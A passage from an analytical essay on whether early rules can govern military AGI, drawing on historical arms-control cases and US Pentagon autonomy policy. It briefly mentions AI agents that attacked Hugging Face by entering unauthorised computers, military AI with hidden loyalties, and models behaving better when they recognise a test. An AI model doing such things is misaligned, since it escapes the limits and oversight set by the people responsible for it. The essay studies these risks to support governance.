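The early rule and waiting are equally good when c is 25. The early rule is better than waiting below that and worse above it, and once c is above about 43, it is worse than having no rule at all. So a critic who says that early rules will be wrong must also show that a wrong rule would do at least a quarter as much harm as a right one would do good.

### What a revision clause changes

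A revision clause lets governments correct a rule when they learn more, which is Collingridge's advice applied to the rule itself. Assume that any correction comes halfway through the rule's useful life. A corrected rule is then worth 50, and the bad version has cost only half of c. If r is the chance that governments correct a badly aimed rule, the early rule is worth:

18 + 0.42 × r × 50 − 0.42c × (1 − r/2)

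Leaving the late rule as it was, the clause changes how harmful a mistake can be before waiting is better.

| What happens to a badly aimed early rule | The early rule is better if c is below |
|---|---|
| It stays in force | 25 |
| Governments correct it with a chance of 10% | 32 |
| Governments correct it with a chance of 50% | 69 |
| It lapses halfway, and only well-aimed rules are renewed | 53 |

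A clause that requires every state to agree to a correction may not help much. The technology will have arrived by then, so the correction will face the same opposition as a late rule, which had a 10% chance of adoption. It would be better to settle in advance who may revise the rule and what evidence will require them to review it. An expiry date removes bad rules without anyone's consent, but it also gives a state that dislikes a good rule an easy way to end it. If nobody renewed any rules, even the good ones would last only half as long, and the early rule would be better only if c were below about 5.

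None of these numbers is an estimate for AGI. They also rest on the assumption that aim and adoption are independent, which makes early rules look better than they are. Diplomats often win signatures by making a rule so vague that it hardly constrains anyone. For example, a promise to use AI "responsibly" may be very likely to be adopted but have almost no value.

### Does a rule need to know how the machine works?

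How often early rules miss their target depends largely on whether they restrict a mechanism or an effect. A rule on a mechanism restricts a method or component, such as the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A rule on an effect restricts an outcome, such as an AI system entering computers outside its authorised targets. Writing a rule on a mechanism requires knowing how the technology will work, while writing one on an effect mainly requires knowing what people want to avoid.

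Rules on mechanisms can become obsolete quickly. Training efficiency now triples each year, so if a limit on training compute only just prevents a dangerous capability today, developers could reach that capability in three years with about one twenty-seventh of the permitted compute. A rule can also target the wrong mechanism. A 2017 ban on AGI as JASON conceived it, with goals of its own, might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A ban on unauthorised access to other people's computers would have covered them, however they worked.

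This is close to Brey's generic approach, and it partly answers the objection that early rules must be wrong. Genus and Stirling, writing about Collingridge, make the related point that avoiding big mistakes may require knowledge of a class of similar decisions rather than of the particular technology. People have long experience of subordinates who exceed their orders, weapons that fail and rulers who misuse armies, and they can apply that experience to AGI before they understand the technology.

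Rules based on effects also have drawbacks. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre more easily than they can establish whether a person really decided to fire. Breaches may also come to light only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is permanent. A rule against permanent harm therefore has to set a condition that people can test beforehand, such as whether operators can stop an unauthorised action in time. Testers can time this without a theory of how the model thinks, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in a war.

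Enforcing rules about some effects does require knowledge of the mechanism, even if writing them doesn't. Anyone can write a rule that a military AI system must have no hidden loyalty to one person, but auditors need methods to detect such a loyalty, and those may not exist yet for AGI.

In the model, a rule about effects raises the chance of a good aim but may lower obedience. If the chance of a good aim rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the early rule would be worth 30 instead of 18, ignoring the harm from mistakes. That gain would disappear if weaker inspection cut obedience to 60% of its former level. Early rules therefore seem most useful where the harm is easy to recognise in advance, someone can be held responsible for preventing it, and outsiders can check at least part of what that person does.

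### The criteria of preventive arms control

Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studied the military uses of nanotechnology, has worked out what such checks might look like for weapons. Preventive arms control means agreeing limits on a military technology before anyone fields it. In Altmann's procedure, scientists first assess what the technology could physically do, and military analysts consider how armed forces would use it. They then judge the likely results by fixed criteria and, where a danger appears, propose limits and ways to verify them. The criteria, which he set out in his 2006 book *Military Nanotechnology*, fall into three groups:

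- Arms control and law: would the technology undermine existing or planned treaties, breach international humanitarian law or help anyone make weapons of mass destruction?
- Stability: would it make a military confrontation more dangerous, start an arms race or spread to more states and groups?
- People and society: would it endanger human beings, the environment, political systems or the infrastructure that societies depend on?

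Nearly all of these criteria concern effects, so they can be applied to AGI without a theory of how it would work. A fast cyber agent would raise concerns about stability, because its speed would push the other side to stop requiring human approval, and about humanitarian law if it disabled a hospital on the way to its target. The criteria also help planners consider dangers beyond the most dramatic one. For example, a robot army that obeys one leader would threaten its own country's political system even if it broke no arms treaty and left the balance between states unchanged.

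Altmann's procedure is weaker at its first and last steps. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence could invent, whereas a physicist can calculate how far a small drone might fly on a given battery. Verification is easiest when a limit applies to something an inspector can measure. For nanotechnology, Altmann proposed a ban on mobile robots below a certain size, with few exceptions, and a ten-year moratorium on non-medical implants in soldiers' bodies. An inspector can measure a robot's size, but two copies of the same AI model may look identical even though one has permission to launch an attack and the other writes reports.

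His criteria also depend on governments being able to identify and limit a military technology. Most work on general AI is civilian, so a treaty that covers only armed forces would leave most of it unrestricted. Such a treaty could still limit what armies connect to AI models and which decisions they hand over to them. The ten-year moratorium is another way to handle ignorance, since it commits governments to wait without requiring them to know now what they will think of the technology after ten years.

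## What happened when rules came before the technology?

At the 1899 Hague peace conference, governments agreed not to drop bombs from the air for five years, a promise much like Altmann's moratorium. They also signed a declaration against gas shells. No army was using either weapon at the time. Within sixteen years, German airships had bombed London and German chlorine had poisoned soldiers at Ypres. Five later attempts to write rules early, for technologies from gene splicing to mirror-image bacteria, had more varied results.

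### Bombs from balloons

*Declaration (IV,1)*, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), banned dropping bombs from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". This wording was broad enough to include the aeroplane, which nobody had yet flown, so narrow wording does not explain why the ban failed.

The delegates at The Hague gave up very little by banning bombing from balloons. In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) found only a handful of earlier attempts, all of them failures. In 1849 the Austrians sent small balloons with bombs towards Venice, and the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Some delegates worried about civilians, and the Dutch general den Beer Poortugael foresaw gas falling on troops from the sky. Others, on Royse's reading, agreed to the ban because balloons that couldn't be steered were poor weapons. France's General Mounier wanted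 a time limit because better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war".

By the time the ban lapsed in September 1905, steerable airships and the Wright brothers' aeroplane were flying. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907 until a third could meet. The third never met, so the renewal is formally still in force, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons* explains. But France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out of it, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and German airships began raiding Britain in 1915. Neither country was breaking the ban, because each had let its commitment expire. The time limit had made the ban easy to accept, but it also let countries drop it easily once the weapon worked.

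### Gas shells and gas cylinders

The gas declaration had no expiry date, but its wording was much narrower. In the ICRC's text, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties promised "to abstain from the use of projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration therefore banned gas only when it was delivered by a projectile with no other purpose. A party could leave with a year's notice.

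Germany, France and Russia ratified the declaration in 1900 and Britain joined in 1907, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. The United States never joined. Its delegate, the naval captain Alfred Mahan, cast the only vote against it. He thought it illogical to object to choking men with gas when everyone accepted sinking a ship at night and drowning hundreds. Secretary of State John Hay, who wrote Mahan's instructions, did not want to give up a weapon that might prove more humane than existing ones.

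Germany had not developed gas for military use before the First World War. Its army turned to gas once the trenches had stopped both sides from advancing, as Heller describes in *Chemical Warfare in World War I*. The General Staff's one guideline to its chemists was to get round the declaration, which covered only shells whose sole object was to spread gas. They designed a shell that held seven pounds of an irritant and also an explosive charge that scattered splinters. In January 1915 the army fired more than 18,000 of these shells at Russian positions at Bolimov, but it was too cold for the chemical to vaporise.

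The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from commercial cylinders and letting the wind carry it. A cylinder is not a projectile, so this also complied with the letter of the declaration. On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders containing 168 tons of chlorine. Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap more than four miles wide, but the Germans had no reserves ready to exploit it. A month later a British minister, Harold Tennant, told Parliament that the declaration did cover only projectiles, but that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915).

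This rule probably would have failed even if it had named the harm instead of the device, though naming the harm is the usual lesson and good advice. Haber used cylinders mainly because shells could not deliver enough gas, so the loophole was more a convenience than a cause. The same conference had also adopted regulations that banned poison in general, without mentioning projectiles, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* treats the gas declaration as an application of that older ban. The broader rule did not stop Germany either. By 1916 both sides were firing shells whose main purpose was to spread lethal gas, which is very hard to reconcile with even the declaration's narrow wording.

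Restraint also failed because each side could justify using gas by citing the other's use of it. The French army had used tear gas grenades since August 1914, though 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* calls them extremely ineffective. After Ypres, the British and French hesitated to retaliate with gas because they feared a wider gas war. The British cabinet relented when its commander in France reported that having no gas would seriously damage his soldiers' morale. Five months after Ypres, the British released 150 tons of chlorine at Loos, and some drifted back into their own trenches.

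### Asilomar

In the next case, recombinant DNA, scientists made the rules themselves. Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed in 1973 that joining DNA this way was fairly easy. Paul Berg of Stanford University had earlier planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

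In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. In their summary statement, they called for sealed laboratories for the riskier work and for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH),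 the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines and required the researchers it funded to follow them.

Researchers had some reason to follow the rules because they could lose their grants. In 1977 a San Francisco team working on the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet certified, and said it had destroyed the material and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost federal funding. Experience suggested that most of the feared hazards were small or absent. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and within a few years it had exempted most routine experiments.

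Asilomar is good evidence that an early rule can be followed, and loosened if it proves too strict, but poor evidence that early rules prevent disasters, since there may have been none to prevent. The field was also unusually easy to organise because a few hundred people had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public money, and the pause delayed their work by months rather than ending their careers.

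The conference offers limited lessons for armed forces because its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons, took effect a month later but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, then broke it by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly to exploit the new genetics. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued. Civilian researchers using the same genetic technique kept to a voluntary code.

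### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. Nobody could show how much extra rain this produced. FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention* reports that in July 1972 the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it later proved feasible. In 1974 President Ford approved talks with the Soviet Union that led to a treaty, according to Weather Modification History, an educational website.

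The UN General Assembly backed the resulting convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and states began signing it in May 1977. The US Senate approved it by 98 votes to none. Nearly 80 states now belong to it.

The negotiators defined the banned techniques by their effect, so the convention covers any technique for changing the Earth "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". It applies equally to cloud seeding and to an artificial earthquake that nobody knows how to cause. According to an ICRC factsheet (2026), using such a technique is unlawful if the purpose is hostile, another member state suffers damage, and the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. The convention therefore allows an attack that is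 small, brief and mild, which might include muddying one road for a fortnight. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) notes in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* that states have tried to clarify or remove this threshold.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. It would be hard to prove that a drought was caused deliberately. No state is known to have broken the convention, but no state is known to have been able to create a storm or an earthquake useful as a weapon. Of the techniques the convention covers, only cloud seeding existed in 1977, and its military results had been disappointing. The convention will face its first serious test if a state learns to cool or dry a region on purpose.

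### Blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers came when the weapons were much closer to use. According to FAS, the lens of the eye focuses a laser beam on the retina, so even a weak beam can destroy fine vision, and a stronger one can cause bleeding inside the eye. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser meant to injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could do the same.

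In January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson said a ban on blinding laser weapons was not advisable, because the trouble it would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Nine months later the United States accepted one, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The wording helps explain the change. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep their rangefinders, target markers and the lasers they point at enemy sensors.

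The ban on blinding lasers is harder to evade than the 1899 ban on gas shells. It applies to lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a designer can't escape it by adding a second purpose, as German chemists did in putting splinters in a gas shell. But it protects only the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, which leaves out a soldier looking through binoculars. It also exempts blindness that is a side effect of lawful laser use, though Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) requires armies to take feasible precautions, including training. Because the ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, an inspector who finds a powerful one may be unable to tell whether it is illegal.

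The protocol on blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998 and now has more than 100 members, including China, Russia and the United States. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995, and no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers on a large scale since. Dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily, have become common. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied. Of the early rules for weapons, this is probably the one most likely to have changed what armies bought.

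### Machines that nobody built

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that tiny machines might one day build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and multiplied without limit, they could in theory consume much of the living world. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the safety proposals from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* through years of discussion among members of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In February 1999, the institute held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write guidelines.

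The June 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's voluntary nanotechnology guidelines stated that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The Institute also foresaw an "unprecedented set of military, security and environmental issues". By 2004, a design for a desktop factory avoided the danger of uncontrolled replication, because its machines would not work once removed from the factory. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) was the sixth draft of the guidelines.

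Nobody has built either the replicators or the factory, so the guidelines have never had anything to regulate. Critics can reasonably say that people spent years on an imaginary danger while actual nanotechnology produced new coatings and particles that raised ordinary questions of toxicity. If this was a mistake, it did little harm. A few dozen people wrote the guidelines, nobody had to change a product, and thinking about safety early may have pushed engineers towards designs that did not need free-living replicators. The guidelines still compare poorly with Asilomar's, because the nanotechnologists could only redraft them, while Berg and his colleagues could test their fears in a laboratory and relax their rules when the results came in.

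### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case, mirror bacteria, could turn out like either of those. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

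In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Several of the scientists had been trying to make them, and the warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria appear to offer few benefits to give up. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, offered a strategic advantage, and some people once hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours.

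The follow-up was quick by the standards of diplomacy, but none of the resulting statements legally binds a laboratory. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed an appeal at an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, and conferences in Paris and Manchester followed, according to ECOticias. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on risky research, and the biosecurity specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate moratorium.

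Research has continued. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built some of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that most experts still think a complete organism is one to three decades away.

It is hard to decide where research on mirror life should stop. Small mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and nobody proposes banning them. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that a complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins could be a key step towards a living organism. A rule that forbids only the finished bacterium lets researchers do nearly all the work that someone malicious would later need to make one, but a rule that stops research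 earlier gives up useful medicine. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as a weapon, whatever their origin. The gap is in civilian research, where most work on general AI also takes place.

### The cases side by side

The Hague conference produced two rules, so the six cases make seven rows.

| Rule | How close the technology was | What the rule names | Military value expected at the time | Ease of verification | Outcome |
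|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Earlier attempts had failed; useful aircraft were about a decade away | A method, broadly worded | Low, but likely to rise | Easy, since bombing is public | Lapsed in 1905; most great powers refused to renew it |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No army had them; large-scale use came 15 years later | A device with a single purpose | Uncertain | Use is visible, preparation is not | Germany evaded it in 1915, and others followed |
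| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Laboratories could already do it | Experiments and precautions against an effect, escape | Not considered | Moderate, through grants and publications | Researchers complied, and the NIH later relaxed it |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Cloud seeding existed; most of the rest did not | An effect | Low or unproven | Hard | No known breach, but little temptation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes existed and one model was on sale | A device, defined by its intended effect | Moderate | Hard, because it depends on design intent | No known large-scale use |
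| Self-replicating nanomachines, 1999–2006 | Nobody has built them | Mostly an effect, uncontrolled copying | Speculative | Unknown | Never tested |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | One to three decades away | An organism | Low, since they would endanger their maker too | Hard in the early stages | No such organism and no binding ban by late 2026 |

### Do only useless weapons get banned?

Royse concluded from the Hague conferences that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". His best example is the explosive bullet, which states banned in 1868, when nobody was using it in war. In 1923 a commission of jurists proposed allowing it again for aircraft, because it had proved effective in the First World War. The same commission drafted limits on bombing cities, but no state had ratified them by 1928. Royse correctly predicted that air forces would bomb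 cities in the next war regardless of the law.

Harvard International Review's *Weapons and the Law of Warfare* makes the less stark claim that bans tend to cover weapons that do little that other weapons can't, that endanger their own user, or that lose their advantage once the enemy has them too. Only the first of these reasons makes a weapon useless. Gas fits the third, since it gave Germany a few hours of surprise at Ypres and then added to the suffering on both sides.

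This objection becomes impossible to refute if we call every weapon that stays banned useless, so a fairer test is what armies were doing before the ban. Nobody was spending much on balloon bombs in 1899, and Germany still had no gas programme when war broke out in August 1914. States therefore gave up little by making either promise, and they abandoned both when the weapons began to look useful. The United States had flown cloud-seeding missions for five years before that ban, with little to show for them. These cases support Royse. The laser protocol fits less well, because two large armies were interested in the weapon and the United States at first opposed a ban. Even so, armies gave up little by agreeing not to blind soldiers, because they could still shoot them.

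A weapon's usefulness also depends on who has it. In 1805 the American inventor Robert Fulton showed the British government that an underwater bomb could sink a ship. According to the introduction to Royse's book, Admiral St Vincent had called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of war that a country that commanded the seas did not want. Britain dropped Fulton because his invention might work. A leading state can therefore have a selfish reason to restrict an effective weapon if it would mainly help weaker rivals catch up.

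The best reply to Royse is that a ban can itself make a weapon less useful. Weapons take years to develop, and a government will hesitate to pay for one that its generals may never have permission to use. Let V be the value of a weapon if an army uses it, p the chance that it ever will, and C the cost of developing it. A government goes ahead if:

p × V > C

Suppose C is 20 and p is 0.5 without a ban. The government then develops any weapon with a value above 40. If a ban cuts p to 0.1, it develops only weapons with a value above 200. The ban therefore changes the decision only for weapons worth between 40 and 200. The government would not develop a weapon worth 30 even without the ban, and it would develop one worth 500 despite the ban. Royse was probably right about weapons of very low or very high value, and the laser protocol suggests that some weapons fall in between.

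The Second World War gives the reply some support. A 1925 protocol had banned the use of poisonous gases in war, however they were delivered, and Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, though both had large stocks. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason, but the ban may have strengthened that fear, since the first side to use gas would have given the other both a motive and an excuse to retaliate.

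Under this formula, a ban on military uses of general AI seems unlikely to work. If civilian companies have already paid for most of the development, an army's own cost might be 2 instead of 20, and the ban would stop only weapons worth between 4 and 20. An AI agent that can disable an enemy's networks would probably be worth much more than 20. A ban could still work on uses of AI that add little to what an army can already do, or that frighten the army itself.

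Royse thought that states would stop using an effective weapon only if their own societies could not stomach it, and he gave skinning prisoners alive as an example of something modern armies no longer did. Deliberate blinding may now be another. Public disgust does not depend on a treaty, but it is usually a response to injuries people can picture, and a corrupted database is hard to picture.

### What the successes have in common

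Three of the seven rules have held so far: those on recombinant DNA, environmental modification and blinding lasers. In each case, the people they restricted kept most of what they wanted. Biologists went back to work in safer laboratories, governments kept the right to make rain for farmers, and armies kept every type of laser except one. The rules were fairly clear about what remained allowed, which is probably why so many of those affected accepted them.

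Each of the three rules also targeted a harm, or a device defined by the harm its makers intended, and the leaders in the field accepted it before any army or industry depended on the forbidden activity. Germany, France and Britain also accepted the gas declaration early, but once both sides were desperate, neither had a reason to keep it, so early agreement among the leading states is not enough.

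Surprisingly, good verification is not on this list. Two of the three successes have almost none, since nobody inspects lasers to find out what they are for or investigates droughts to find out what caused them. States seem to tolerate weak verification when cheating would gain them little. They are unlikely to tolerate it for a rival's AI if they think that AI could win a war, so these two cases don't suggest that an AI treaty would work without inspections.

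Timing also matters. The two clearest successes came when the technology already existed in laboratories or as prototypes, so people knew what they were regulating but could still give it up. The rule written furthest in advance, for nanomachines, has had no measurable effect. With today's frontier models, some AI dangers, such as agents that break into networks, have reached a similar stage to the two successes. A superintelligence that designs new weapons is closer to the stage nanomachines were at when their rule was written.

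All of this rests on very few cases. Five of the seven rules have had a result, and three of those held. Even if the five were a random sample, that would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they are famous cases, and people remember rules that failed dramatically or that scientists like to celebrate. An early rule that discouraged people from inventing a weapon would leave almost no trace, and so would one that everybody forgot.

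The cases also cannot show what would have happened without the rules. Armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway, and biologists might have become more careful on their own. The conditions tend to occur together, because a weapon that nobody needs is easier to define narrowly and easier for leading states to renounce, so six cases are not enough to show which condition mattered. The successful rules have also faced little pressure. Only the gas declaration bound the main opponents in a long war between great powers, and it was broken less than nine months into the fighting.

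## What has become of the guidelines already written for military AI?

Some rules for military AI are old enough to compare with what armed forces have done since. Ashton Carter, then America's deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive is an internal order that binds the Pentagon's staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

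### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the annual defence act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A person need not approve every attack, although many people think the directive requires it. For example, an officer who understood a drone and the area below it could send it to hunt tanks without seeing the tanks it chose.

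The rule has lasted through several generations of technology because the word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to differ between a ship's gun that stops missiles and a drone over a city. But the word also makes a breach hard to prove. Other requirements are easier to test. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senator Ruben Gallego also wrote to the defence secretary that the directive's procedures keep weapons within a set area and allow operators to stop them (Gallego (2026)).

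Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend a ship or base against sudden attack while a person supervises.

The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon, so it doesn't cover the Army's planned hacking agents or software that recommends targets to an analyst. These are among the military systems most likely to use general-purpose models, so the best-known American rule on autonomy covers little of what an army would first use general AI for. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software between sensor and strike as a weapon system. The directive would then cover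 much of the targeting software, but the Pentagon would have to change its definitions first.

Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped or altered a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) reported nine months after the revision that officials had repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Congress has since asked for more information almost every year. The 2024 defence act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice of each waiver, including the reason for it and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the waiver rule does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

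### Does the duty of human judgment still stand?

Three documents from 2026 have led people to wonder what has become of the guidelines. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first", in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The new targeting doctrine followed in April. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the directive, an obscure internal document, had by then become the centre of a public argument about AI and bombing.

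The doctrine and the Pentagon's public statements seem to contradict each other. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's account, says the passage about AI starting actions under human monitoring comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The doctrine also suggests that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

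Both can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, but neither matches the directive. The official promised a person in the loop, which the directive has never required. The doctrine describes a future with less human involvement than the Pentagon says it has now, though a system with less human involvement could still comply with the directive if a commander understood it and made a real decision to deploy it.

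The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the duty in the 2023 text remains the Pentagon's published policy. In October, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term, according to Military Times. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine, whose latest public edition dates from 2018. It would then have to brief Congress but not inform the public.

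Opinions differ on how much the text needs to change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Gallego worries that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or leave commanders less able to exercise judgment, and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit those risks.

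A yearly review can make an early rule much safer to adopt because the rule can be revised. Under NSPM-11, reviewers must account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI and make sure that AI systems respect the chain of command. But the instruction, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, does not mention accidents or failed tests. If reviewers look mainly at new capabilities, they will probably find more reasons to loosen the rule than to tighten it.

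The Pentagon is preparing to buy many more of these weapons. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command should start operating by 1 October 2027, and the approved mission she quotes concerns speed, scale and cost. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, missiles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A review by three senior officials is practical for a few unusual weapons a year. With dozens of new systems, those officials would have to spend less time on each, grant more waivers or delay the weapons.

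Congress may make the decision instead of the Pentagon. The House draft of the 2027 defence act would allow a year for the update and require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft would write a much more detailed policy into law and repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". If that version became law, a defence secretary could not remove the duty by memo. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee approved the Senate draft, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

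### The ethical principles and the auditors

The Pentagon's broadest rules on AI are the five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including testing, training and oversight, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its findings on these efforts in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

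The auditors found that 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, about four years after the Pentagon set them. In February, the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to help parts of the Pentagon solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that closer collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

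GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, gives their answers.

| What the officials said | How many of the ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
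| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, since the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Some of the ten were early and could still change, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Finding risks is also a good sign, because a team that found none might not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more troubling. People can't switch off a misbehaving system unless they notice the problem, so the promise of "governable" AI means little without monitoring.

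Projects can depart from the tenets without breaking a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction, though the Pentagon has signalled that staff should follow them. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter. It had not carried them out by 22 October, but the report was then only eight days old. The staffing fix is doubtful because officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

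The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "Responsible AI". GAO reports that under the January strategy, the term means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles instead described limits that the Pentagon placed on itself.

Hegseth has a serious argument for haste. In a speech in January he complained that Pentagon committees work in cycles of months and years, and he expects a long race in military AI. If a rival's AI can find and strike targets in minutes, people could die because of a year's delay. But there is little reason to think that ethics caused the Pentagon's delays, since GAO found that most of the staff meant to oversee it had never been hired. Even before 2026, officials justified Responsible AI partly as a way to speed adoption, because soldiers are more willing to use a system they have reason to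 trust.

### Congress orders a policy for general AI

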